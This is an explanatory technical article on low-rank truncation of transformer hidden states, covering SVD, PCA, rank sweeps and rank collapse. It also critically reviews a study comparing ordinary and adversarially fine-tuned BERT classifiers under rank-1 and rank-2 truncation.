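# Low-rank truncation of hidden representations as a test of what a model needs

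## What it means to limit the rank of a layer's activations

Low-rank truncation is a way to estimate how much of a neural network's internal state a task depends on. A language model represents each word or word fragment of its input as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which each layer revises. An experimenter picks a layer, keeps only a few independent directions of variation in those numbers, runs the rest of the network on the result, and counts how many answers are still right. If a classifier of film reviews works as well with two directions as with 768, then most of what the layer holds is unnecessary for classifying those reviews.

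Published estimates of how many directions a model needs range from one or two to several hundred. Part of this range reflects real differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from experimenters' choices about which directions to keep, what to feed them to, and how large a loss to tolerate.

### Hidden states, token matrices and heads

Most of the models concerned are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector of d numbers that the layer holds for it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model whose base version has 12 layers and d = 768. Stacking the hidden states of an input's n tokens as rows gives the token matrix H, with n rows and d columns. For a 20-token sentence, H is a 20-by-768 matrix at every layer of the base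 version.

A layer is then a function from one such matrix to another of the same shape, as Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2025) write it in *MaxPoolBERT*. This makes truncation practical, because an experimenter can replace H between any two layers with a simpler matrix of the same shape, and the next layer will run on it without modification.

BERT first trains on unlabelled text, filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning adapts it to a task: developers add a small output layer and go on training all the weights on labelled examples. For classification that output layer, the classification head, takes in a single hidden state. Every input to BERT begins with an artificial token, [CLS], and the head receives its final-layer vector c. With K classes the head is a K-by-d matrix W, and the predicted probabilities are

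softmax(Wc),

where softmax turns K scores into K positive numbers that add up to 1. Devlin and colleagues warn that c is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning, so a truncation result for a fine-tuned BERT need not carry over to the model it started from.

The other rows of H affect the answer indirectly, through [CLS]. Within each layer, self-attention lets every token's vector draw on the others, so information from the whole sentence reaches [CLS] over several layers. Truncating the token matrix at layer 6 can therefore change the answer through any row. After the last layer, only the first row affects the answer. Some usable information never reaches [CLS]. When Behrendt and colleagues gave [CLS] one extra attention step over the final layer, BERT's average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, rose from 79.63 to 80.70.

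Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 or Llama 2, have no classification head of this kind. They multiply the last token's final hidden state by a large matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Classifying an input then means comparing the scores of a few candidate words.

### Cutting a matrix to rank r

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. Suppose a layer has two numbers per token, and an input has four tokens with hidden states (5, 1), (1, 5), (2, 2) and (4, 4). These hidden states form the rows of a matrix, which has rank 2 because the first two rows are not multiples of each other. In a matrix of rank 1, every row would be a multiple of a single vector.

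To find the best direction to keep, one uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

H = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the d-dimensional space of hidden states. Each uᵢ has one entry per token, giving that token's relative share of the direction, and the singular value σᵢ gives the strength of the piece. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) builds the pieces greedily. Among all directions v of length 1, v₁ is the one that makes the vector Hv longest, and that length is σ₁. Then v₂ is the direction that makes Hv longest among those at right angles to v₁, and so on. In practice, one can compute the same directions as the eigenvectors of HᵀH, which have eigenvalues σᵢ².

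For the four tokens, HᵀH has 46 in both diagonal entries (25 + 1 + 4 + 16) and 30 in the other two (5 + 5 + 4 + 16). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 76, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, so σ₁ = √76 ≈ 8.7 and σ₂ = √16 = 4. Truncating to rank 1 keeps only the first piece, which replaces each row with its perpendicular projection onto the diagonal line through (1, 1). Tokens C and D don't change because they already lie on that line, and A and B both move to (3, 3).

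The discarded remainder is (2, −2) for A and (−2, 2) for B, and its squared entries add up to 16, which equals σ₂². No other rank-1 matrix has a smaller error. By the Eckart–Young theorem, of all matrices of rank at most r, the truncated SVD has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original, and this minimum equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. Eckart and Young proposed the result in 1936 and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to a wide family of other error measures, according to *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015). *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (2023) proves the theorem using one inequality, which states that the overlap between two matrices cannot exceed the sum of the products of their singular values, taken in order. Because a matrix of rank r has only r nonzero singular values, the squares of H's singular values beyond the first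 r must all count as error.

The theorem concerns squared error, but a task may depend on something else. In the example, the truncated matrix keeps 76 of the original 92 units of squared length, or 83%, yet A and B have become identical, so no classifier could tell them apart from their vectors. An approximation that kept only the direction (1, −1) would have a much larger error, 76, but would separate them perfectly. Agron notes more generally that the SVD gives the closest matrix under a particular measure of error, and is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when an application needs a different measure.

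### Principal components and the mean

In principal component analysis (PCA), an experimenter collects hidden states from many inputs, stacks them as rows of a matrix, subtracts their average μ from each row, and takes the SVD. The directions vᵢ are the principal components, ordered by how much the data vary along them. With N rows, the variance along vᵢ is σᵢ²/(N − 1).

Subtracting the average, or centring, is easy to forget and can change the answer completely. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, show that the SVD route gives true principal components only if it includes this step. Their argument rests on an identity. If H̄ is the centred matrix, then

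HᵀH = H̄ᵀH̄ + n μμᵀ,

so without centring, n times the squared length of the mean piles up along the mean's own direction. The four tokens average (3, 3), whose squared length is 18. Four times 18 is 72, and of the 76 units along (1, 1) only 4 are left once the mean is gone. Along (1, −1) there are still 16. The first principal component is therefore (1, −1)/√2, the very direction that the uncentred truncation threw away.

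| Token | Original | Rank 1, uncentred | Mean plus one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | (5, 1) |
| B | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (1, 5) |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| D | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (3, 3) |

The last column has a squared error of 4 instead of 16. This lower error is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, because a mean plus one component is a matrix of rank 2. The two procedures also lose different distinctions, because one merges A with B and the other merges C with D.

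*Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first uncentred direction lies almost along the mean in practice, as it does in the example. This leads to a common rule of thumb, which Kim and You partly support, that when the mean is large, r + 1 uncentred directions approximate the data about as well as the mean and r principal components. So "rank 5" in one study and "five components" in another can differ by one direction.

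### Three sources of directions

The most literal method is per-input truncation. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, take the token matrix of one sentence at one layer and replace it with

SVDᵣ(H) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The truncated matrix equals HVᵣVᵣᵀ, where H holds a sentence's activations, with one d-dimensional row per token, and the columns of Vᵣ are the first r right singular vectors of H. Computing it requires no dataset or labels. The formula does not subtract the mean, so if a sentence's tokens share a large common component, rank-1 truncation will mostly preserve that component. Sentence length also limits the rank, since a ten-token sentence cannot have a rank above 10 however large d is. Because each sentence gets its own directions, truncating every sentence to rank 1 does not confine the whole dataset to one dimension.

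A fixed projection does put all inputs into one common subspace. The experimenter computes r directions beforehand, puts them in the columns of a d-by-r matrix P, and sends every hidden state h to

μ + PPᵀ(h − μ).

The truncated vector still has d numbers, as the next layer requires. A new classifier can instead take the r coordinates Pᵀ(h − μ) directly. The directions usually come from PCA, so the results depend on the dataset used to fit it. In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, Matton and de Oliveira (2019) fitted one set of directions on [CLS] vectors of Wikipedia sentences and another on the texts they wanted to classify, and compared both with randomly chosen coordinates of the vector. PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance for the prediction. P can also be random. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) projects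 token matrices through one randomly drawn matrix, which stays fixed across the prompts being compared.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much it helps to choose directions separately for each input. It set aside the first principal component and described each token's hidden state with 64 of the remaining ones. Using the same 64 for every token left 54% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2, while picking the 64 largest for each token left 36%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 74% and 64%. However, the list of which 64 were picked is itself information about the token. Similarly, the r directions chosen in per-input truncation can carry information about the input that the number r doesn't count.

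A learned projection drops variance as the criterion altogether. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, train an r-by-d matrix Π together with a probe g, a classifier that takes frozen hidden states as input, so that the prediction is

g(Πh).

Training adjusts both to predict the labels. It can keep a direction with tiny variance if that direction helps the task, whereas PCA would discard it at low rank. However, the method needs labels and a different Π for every task. Some of the final score may also come from the trained parts rather than the language model.

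### What turns the remainder into a prediction

Whatever survives the cut has to go through a readout before anyone can measure accuracy. One option is to leave the rest of the network in place. Writing Lᵢ for the i-th of m layers, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute

Lₘ(… Lᵢ₊₁(SVDᵣ(Lᵢ(… L₁(x))))),

with every weight unchanged, and the model's usual head then gives its answer. This tests the model's own computation. It is also severe, since the later layers receive vectors unlike any they met in training, and a wrong answer may come from that unfamiliarity even if the relevant information is still there.

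If the cut comes after the last layer, the existing linear head is applied directly to the truncated [CLS] vector ĉ, giving softmax(Wĉ). Softmax depends only on the differences between the K class scores, and these differences depend on at most K − 1 directions of c. For a two-class task, one direction is therefore always enough to reproduce every decision the head makes. The experiment tests whether the directions with the most variance include that one.

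The third option is to train a new classifier on the truncated vectors, as Matton and de Oliveira did with a linear one. Accuracy then measures how much information can be recovered from the vectors, whether or not the model uses it. Even without truncation, a new readout can do much better than the original. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, used hidden states from block 15 of Mistral 7B, a 32-block language model, to predict the full model's next token. The model's own final head agreed with the full model 5.5% of the time. A head of the same type agreed 30.2% of the time after 500 steps of training on the same hidden states. Much of the information was present at block 15 in a form that the original head could not use. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of word representations, makes the general point that "a hidden layer is only meaningful relative to what reads it".

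### Reading a rank sweep

A rank sweep repeats the measurement for many values of r and plots the score against r. To get one number out of the curve, one has to decide what loss still counts as "enough". Hernandez and Andreas set a tolerance α and look for the smallest r with

S(full) − S(r) ≤ α,

where S(full) is the accuracy of a probe on the whole hidden state and S(r) that of a probe on the r-dimensional one. Their α is 0.05, or five percentage points. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, ask instead for 90% of the best accuracy. If the best is 96%, the first rule demands 91% and the second 86.4%, and on a slowly rising curve the two can give quite different ranks. The spacing of the tested ranks matters as well. Hernandez and Andreas try every value up to 32 and then go on to 64, 128 and so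 forth, so a reported 256 means only that 128 was too few.

The study by Harley and colleagues shows that the number of dimensions a layer needs can depend on the classifier used to read it. The network is ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight main blocks, trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. Harley and colleagues projected each block's activations onto the first principal components and trained three new classifiers on the result. In the early blocks, the accuracy curves diverge at about 100 components. A classifier that takes a vote among the ten nearest training pictures peaks there and then gets worse, while one that picks the class with the nearest average levels off. A support vector machine, which draws flat boundaries between classes, keeps improving as components are added, so the low-variance directions hold useful information that the other two cannot exploit. From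 the fifth block on, all three curves rise steeply within ten components and then stay flat, so the number of dimensions needed is the same for all three classifiers.

A plateau like that usually means the remaining directions add nothing for the readout in question. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found one in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, when it was given sequences from a random process with unobserved states. Linear probes used to estimate the probabilities that an ideal statistician would assign to those states stopped improving at roughly 64 to 128 components. More predictable sequences required very few components, so the plateau depends on the task as well as the model.

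Keeping more components can make a model's predictions worse. *SymTorch* (2026) compressed the vectors going into and out of one part of a language model and let the rest of the model run. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. With the number of input components fixed, adding output components first lowered perplexity and then raised it. The proposed explanation is that the later components reintroduce noisy directions that disrupt the layers downstream.

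Sweeps that remove directions instead of keeping them can also give non-monotonic curves. In one case from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies subspaces tied to the language of a text, a probe trained before the removal scored 0.925 with ten directions removed and 0.995 with a hundred removed. Probes retrained after the removal scored at least 0.997 in every setting, and removing random directions caused no loss. When a curve is non-monotonic, the smallest rank that meets the tolerance is a poor guide to results at higher ranks, so the full curve is needed.

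### Low-rank weights and low-rank updates

Limiting the rank of activations is different from limiting the rank of weight matrices. Engineers do the latter to save memory, replacing a large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones. This restricts one step of the computation for all inputs, but the hidden states can keep their full rank because a transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received. The warning about squared error also applies to weight matrices. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), truncating a trained matrix to rank 64 by SVD raised its prediction error by 54%, while a matrix trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank version.

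*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. For a k-by-d matrix W, *BaLoRA* (2026) gives A the shape r by d and B the shape k by r. The small r limits the rank of the change to the weights, not the rank of the original weights or the activations, so a model with rank-8 updates can still spread its hidden states over all d dimensions.

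## Rank-1 and rank-2 sentence matrices in fine-tuned BERT

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs. They applied per-input truncation at ranks 1 and 2 to BERT-base classifiers on four datasets, truncating one layer at a time and leaving the later layers unchanged. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy when truncated, and the researchers take this as a sign that these models have richer representations. The experiment doesn't provide enough evidence to infer richness from lost accuracy.

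### Ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights θ to lower the loss ℓ, a penalty for wrong predictions, on each training text. Adversarial fine-tuning first searches for a small change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to do well on the changed input. There is no such thing as a slightly altered word, so the change δ goes into the vectors that represent the words at the network's input. The objective is

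min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ],

where f is the model with weights θ, xᵢ holds the input vectors of text i, yᵢ is its label, and ε limits the length of δ.

The search for δ starts at a random point and takes 20 steps. If g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, each step computes

δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖, and then δ ← δ/max(1, ‖δ‖/ε).

The second operation shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer. The step size α was a fifth of ε, so five steps in a straight line lead from the centre to the boundary, and the remaining steps can be used to search along it for points with higher loss. The weights are updated only after this search, using only the perturbed text. In image recognition, the method protects classifiers against attackers who tamper with pixels, but language researchers mostly use it because it helps models generalise.

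Both versions of each model trained for 6,000 steps, in batches of 32, on texts of at most 128 tokens. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the development set, which was kept out of training. The last two columns give the average accuracy over ten random reorderings of each text's words.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Adversarial | Ordinary, shuffled | Adversarial, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
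| DBpedia | 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 99.37 | 99.33 | 94.57 | 93.95 |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentence | 96.76 | 96.47 | 81.21 | 72.62 |
| AG News | 4 news topics | 94.34 | 93.72 | 90.24 | 88.63 |
| MR | positive or negative film review | 87.05 | 86.94 | 71.25 | 68.55 |

The two versions perform almost equally well on intact texts. The largest gap is 0.62 percentage points, on AG News, so a large difference under truncation can't be due to one version being the better classifier.

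### Accuracy after truncation

At both ranks, the adversarial models were less accurate than the ordinary ones throughout the network. The gap was large, and clearest in the middle layers. Ebrahimi and colleagues also conclude from the accuracy curves that BERT compresses its representations towards the higher layers. They plot the truncated accuracies but don't list the values in a table, so the direction of the effect is better documented than its size.

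They fine-tuned each model only once. Every reported value is the average of the ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with the best development-set accuracy. Ten checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and the order of their training examples, so averaging them gives little indication of how much the gap between the two models would change in a second run, and fine-tuned BERT models can vary noticeably from run to run. The curves also stop at rank 2. The gap might close at rank 3 or persist to rank 30, which would suggest quite different things about the representations.

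### How much fits into a rank-1 matrix

Because each text keeps its own direction, a good score at rank 1 does not mean that the task needs only one dimension. Counting the free numbers in a low-rank matrix shows how much room is left. An n-by-d matrix of rank r is the product of an n-by-r and an r-by-d matrix, which together have r(n + d) entries. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, uses this count for low-rank weight updates. It is slightly too high as a measure of freedom, because many pairs of factors give the same product: one can multiply the first factor by any invertible r-by-r matrix and the second by its inverse. Subtracting the r² entries of that matrix leaves

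r(n + d − r)

free numbers. With n = 128 tokens and d = 768, this comes to 895 at rank 1 and 1,788 at rank 2, compared with 98,304 for the full matrix. Of the 895, 767 fix the direction that all the tokens share, and 128 place the tokens along it. A rank-1 token matrix therefore has more free numbers than a complete, untruncated [CLS] vector, which has 768.

Truncating each sentence's matrix separately can preserve information that a fixed projection removes. Suppose a layer has two numbers per token. Sentence A has the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 0), and sentence B has (0, 1) and (0, 1). Each sentence's matrix already has rank 1, so per-input truncation to rank 1 changes nothing. A fixed rank-1 projection uses the same direction for both sentences. If we stack all four rows without subtracting the mean, the squared entries add up to 1 + 4 = 5 in the first column and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second,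 so the best single direction is (1, 0). Projecting onto it leaves A unchanged and turns both rows of B into (0, 0).

A third sentence, C, with the hidden states (0, −1) and (0, −1) raises the second column's total to 4. This is still less than 5, so the shared direction stays the same and C also becomes all zeros. No classifier could then tell B from C, although they were exact opposites before truncation. Per-input truncation still preserves all three sentences.

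The same thing can happen with 14 classes instead of three sentences. A DBpedia classifier could give every token of a text the same vector, chosen from 14 perpendicular vectors, one for each class. Every token matrix would then have rank 1 and classification would be perfect, yet the hidden states of the whole dataset would span 14 dimensions. Per-input truncation hardly limits how much texts can differ from each other, although it does limit how much tokens can differ within a text.

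### Why token matrices lose rank with depth

The transformer architecture itself tends to produce low-rank sentence matrices. An attention head computes each token's new vector as a weighted average over all the tokens, followed by a linear map, and the averaging brings the tokens' vectors closer together. If two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, their new values are 3 and 7, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 to 4.

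The shrinking also accelerates. A head computes its weights from the token vectors, so as the tokens become more alike, their weights do too, and they end up taking nearly the same average. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, turned this into a theorem about networks made only of attention layers. They write res(X) for what remains of a token matrix X after subtracting the single row that best fits all its rows. If X′ is the output of one attention layer, then

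‖res(X′)‖ ≤ C‖res(X)‖³,

where C depends on the layer's weights. With C = 1, a remainder of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. In the limit all rows are identical, and the matrix has rank 1.

Real transformers don't collapse like this, mainly because of skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so preserve the differences between tokens. Each layer's feed-forward part, which transforms every token separately, can also raise the rank because it is nonlinear. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the remainder quickly shrank towards zero. *Attention is not all you need* concluded that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector inside a layer, has no effect on the collapse. But Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective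 of Graph*, proved that the size of the rescaling affects whether the tokens converge. Kalvakolanu cites a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to full. According to *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), another recent result is that skip connections prevent collapse only when combined with large weights.

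In trained models the collapse is partial but easy to see. Shi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the token vectors of a text, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the last layer of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT that they had fine-tuned to answer questions, the average was above 0.9. This has a direct consequence for truncation. If n token vectors have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of c, replacing each of them with their common average already preserves a share

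(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

of the total squared length, and the rank-1 SVD can only do better. For c = 0.9 and 128 tokens, the share is 90%. Cutting such a layer to rank 1 is a much milder operation than the number 1 suggests.

In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) found the same trend in BERT classifying film-review sentences, and used it to make the model faster. Token vectors grew more similar with depth. By the last layer they were so redundant that predicting from another token's vector instead of [CLS] lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, from a baseline of 92.43%. Their method discards tokens as the text moves through the network. An example schedule starts with 128 tokens and keeps 80 after the first layer, 40 after the sixth and 3 after the last, so the final token matrix has rank at most 3.

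The trend is not uniform. In an ALBERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, Shi and colleagues found that token similarity was lowest at layer 10 of 12 and then rose. The training task also affects similarity. *MOOSComp* (2025) examined a large multilingual encoder whose last-layer similarity was close to 1 before fine-tuning. Training it to label each token separately reduced the similarity somewhat, though it remained high. Text classification needs only one answer per text, so it requires little difference between token representations.

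So the upper layers of a fine-tuned classifier should tolerate truncation well, whatever the training method. The difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning needs a separate explanation.

### The case for richer representations

Ebrahimi and colleagues propose an explanation that also starts from attention. In many classification datasets, a few words are enough to give the answer, such as "stunning" in a film review. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning lets those words dominate the other words' vectors, which pushes the token matrix towards low rank and makes the model behave as if word order hardly mattered. Adversarial training limits the influence of single words, so the token vectors stay more diverse and the model keeps more of the grammar that BERT learned in pretraining. On this account, a rank-1 or rank-2 matrix preserves most of the information in the ordinary model's representations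 but much less of it in the adversarially trained model's.

Most of the evidence concerns grammar. One test masks a word in a sentence and checks whether the model scores the correct word above an ungrammatical one. In Marvin and Linzen's 2018 collection, pretrained BERT is right 95.26% of the time on agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. Ordinary fine-tuning on AG News lowers this to 65.00%, while adversarial fine-tuning lowers it only to 90.68%. The results for SUBJ and MR are similar, but on DBpedia the ordinary model scores slightly higher (95.06%) than the adversarial one (93.54%).

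The researchers chose ε, the permitted size of the disturbance, by looking at performance on the same Marvin–Linzen collection, which gave the adversarial models an opportunity to fit the test that the ordinary models lacked. BLiMP, a separate collection of sentence pairs, is a fairer comparison. The adversarial advantage on pronoun agreement is much smaller there but still consistent, at 3 points for AG News, 7 for SUBJ and 6 for MR. The choice of ε also can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning on AG News did so much damage on Marvin–Linzen.

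Probes for sentence structure give similar results. A linear probe trained to recover dependencies between words from the last layer's vectors scored 66.59% on the ordinary MR model and 74.19% on the adversarial one, compared with 79.29% for BERT before fine-tuning. Rank-limited probes also did better on the adversarial models at every rank tested. Ebrahimi and colleagues then used gradients to measure how strongly each input word influences every other word's vector, and drew a tree of the strongest influences. For three film reviews they show, the ordinary model produced flat trees in which a single word ("tentative", "stunning" or "price") connected directly to all the rest, while the adversarial model's trees had two or three levels.

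This is good evidence that adversarial fine-tuning preserves more grammatical information, but its connection to the truncation result is weaker. A probe can recover grammar that the classifier never uses, and the truncation experiment measures only classification. The two effects also don't match especially well by layer. For MR, the advantage in recovering sentence structure grows from a little over one point at layer 8 to 7.6 points at the last layer, whereas the truncation gap is clearest in the middle of the network. The two could still be related, because truncating a middle layer also disturbs all the layers that follow. It would help to know whether the datasets with a large grammatical advantage also have a large truncation gap. If they do, DBpedia should have the smallest gap, since the two versions do about equally well on its grammar tests.

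The test on shuffled texts comes closest to showing a link, because it also measures classification accuracy. On SUBJ, shuffling lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by about 16 points and the adversarial model's by 24, which suggests that the adversarial model uses word order more. But shuffling and truncation are both large disturbances, and the adversarial model may do worse on both because it tolerates large disturbances poorly.

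### Three other explanations

One alternative is that the later layers fail only because truncated inputs are unfamiliar to them. At rank 1, the hidden state of token j is sⱼv, a multiple of one vector v. Every attention head in the next layer then gives token j a weight, as seen from token i, proportional to

exp(tᵢsⱼ),

where tᵢ is a single number that depends on the head and on token i. All other terms are the same for every j and cancel out. The head can only favour tokens with a high s or tokens with a low s. It cannot look for, say, the noun that belongs to a verb, if finding that noun requires a second property. A model whose later layers still rely on such searches would lose more accuracy than one that has already copied the decisive word into every token.

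This could be what happens in the adversarial models, and it would fit the account based on grammar, but it would not show that the truncated matrix lacks the information needed for the right answer. Dong and colleagues similarly warn that removing skip connections from a trained network, as they did in their own experiment, causes a "drastic distribution shift" in the inputs to the feed-forward parts, so the result may misrepresent how those parts normally behave. The control is to retrain the later layers on truncated matrices for both kinds of model. If the gap disappears, the information was present and the original layers could not use it.

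Differences in decision margin could also produce the result. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the correct class leads by 8 points in one model's scores and by 3 in the other's. If truncation cuts each lead by 5 points, the first model still answers correctly and the second does not. Adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because it teaches a model to withstand only small disturbances at the input, and replacing a middle layer's whole token matrix may be a far larger change. Testing this explanation would require recording the margins as well as accuracy, and also adding random noise of the same size as the part that truncation removes. If the adversarially trained models also lose more accuracy with the noise, they are more fragile at that layer in general, and the low rank explains little of the result.

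A third possibility is that truncating to the same rank removes different amounts from the two models. Rank 1 might preserve 90% of the squared length of an ordinary model's token matrices and 70% of an adversarial model's. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report the singular values, so the actual shares are unknown. The natural control is to choose, for each text, the smallest rank that preserves 90% and then compare accuracy. If the gap vanished, that would support the part of their claim that adversarial models have token matrices that are harder to compress, but not the part that those matrices "encode more information". Adding random noise to every token vector would also make a matrix harder to compress, even though the noise carries no information.

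Measuring the singular values is the easiest of these controls and should come first, preferably over several fine-tuning runs. Retraining the later layers takes more work, but it is the only one of these controls that distinguishes missing information from information the later layers can't use.

### Robustness and rank in other models

Results on whether robust training raises the rank of representations are mixed, and most come from image models. If it generally did, the explanation of Ebrahimi and colleagues would be somewhat more plausible.

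Some researchers changed the rank of a model's representations or weights and measured its robustness. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) added a training penalty that pushed an image classifier's hidden representations into a low-dimensional subspace. The classifier became significantly more robust to both random and adversarial noise, without any adversarial training. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) changed the rank of weight matrices instead. During adversarial training, pushing the rank up gave better robustness than pushing it down or leaving it alone, and the study concluded that neither low rank nor robustness implies the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links low dimension to vulnerability to attack. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made an image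 transformer use far fewer than its 384 available dimensions. Features then had to share directions, and the study suggests that attackers can exploit the overlap.

Measurements taken after adversarial training disagree as well. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that it lowered "effective dimensionality", a measure of a model's complexity, by about 23% to 30% in two families of image classifiers, and that lower values generally went with more robustness. Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, looked at a kernel, a table of how similarly a network's weights respond to each pair of training images. They computed its effective rank,

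exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them. The result is 1 if a single direction dominates and N if N directions are equally strong. Over 100 rounds of training, robust networks had the higher values. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, continued to 200 rounds and found that the difference disappeared once they lowered the learning rate. One of their adversarial methods even ended below ordinary training. They concluded that the effective rank of the kernel does not reflect robustness.

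*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers the clearest mechanism for a reduction. It studies small artificial networks that compress 100 input features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while the ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of them. A small disturbance can easily swamp a weak feature, so representing it only adds to the adversarial loss. Dropping features need not lower the rank, since 30 features can still fill all 20 dimensions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that adversarial training makes representations richer.

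*Parseval Networks* (2017) gives the best reason not to expect a general rule relating rank to robustness. It compared two training methods that both made image classifiers more robust. In the upper two layers it examined, the data occupied 0.4% of the available dimensions under one method, and 81% and 56% under the other. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found that networks whose weights had high effective rank were more robust to noise, but it also describes the relationship in the literature as "nuanced and context-dependent".

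Image models may also be poor guides to BERT. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many variables locally describe a dataset's hidden states, using each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Relative to layer size, this number falls with depth in BERT and RoBERTa but rises in image models and in text generators such as Llama 2. Adversarial training also typically lowers image classifiers' accuracy on undisturbed inputs, but leaves that of BERT-type models unchanged or slightly better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that disturbing a Llama 2 chat model's hidden layers during training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, while ordinary adversarial training left the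 structure of that difference largely unchanged.

In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that fine-tuning BERT dramatically increased the number of elongated directions, those along which a dataset's hidden states spread unusually far, and that these directions carried essential linguistic knowledge. This complicates the claim that ordinary fine-tuning oversimplifies representations. However, they measured variation across a dataset, and the number of these directions can grow even while the tokens within each text become more alike.

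None of these studies compares the token matrices of ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned BERT, though this would be easy to measure. Kalvakolanu computed the effective rank of token matrices in GPT-2, using singular values instead of eigenvalues, and found it was about 4 at layer 8 on a small set of sentences. The same calculation on the eight classifiers from the truncation experiment would show directly whether adversarial fine-tuning leaves a text's token representations more diverse.

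## Reading a fine-tuned classifier from a few dimensions

Per-input truncation chooses directions separately for each text. A stricter experiment uses the same few directions for all texts and truncates only the vector that the classification head reads. With only a handful of dimensions, fine-tuned BERT is often nearly as accurate as with all 768. Part of this result follows from the algebra of linear heads and would hold for any model, while the rest depends on how fine-tuning changes the representation.

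### Principal components and single coordinates

Matton and de Oliveira fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDB film reviews (2 classes), AG News (4) and DBpedia (14). They then trained new linear classifiers on reduced versions of the final [CLS] vector. For comparison, they did the same with BERT before fine-tuning.

They first reduced the vector with PCA, using directions fitted to about a million Wikipedia sentences. With five components, the fine-tuned models came within 0.004 percentage points of full accuracy on IMDB (one review out of 25,000), 0.35 on AG News and 1.05 on DBpedia. With 25 components, the gap was 0.02 points on DBpedia and even smaller on the other two.

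In a second experiment, Matton and de Oliveira kept individual coordinates of the vector instead of PCA components. They tried each of the 768 coordinates on the training set, kept the best one, then repeatedly added the coordinate that helped most alongside those already chosen. The table gives the test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before: 1 | Before: 5 | Before: all 768 | After: 1 | After: 5 | After: all 768 |
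|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 67.0 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| AG News | 43.5 | 70.3 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| DBpedia | 17.67 | 53.67 | 99.02 | 60.9 | 99.0 | 99.33 |

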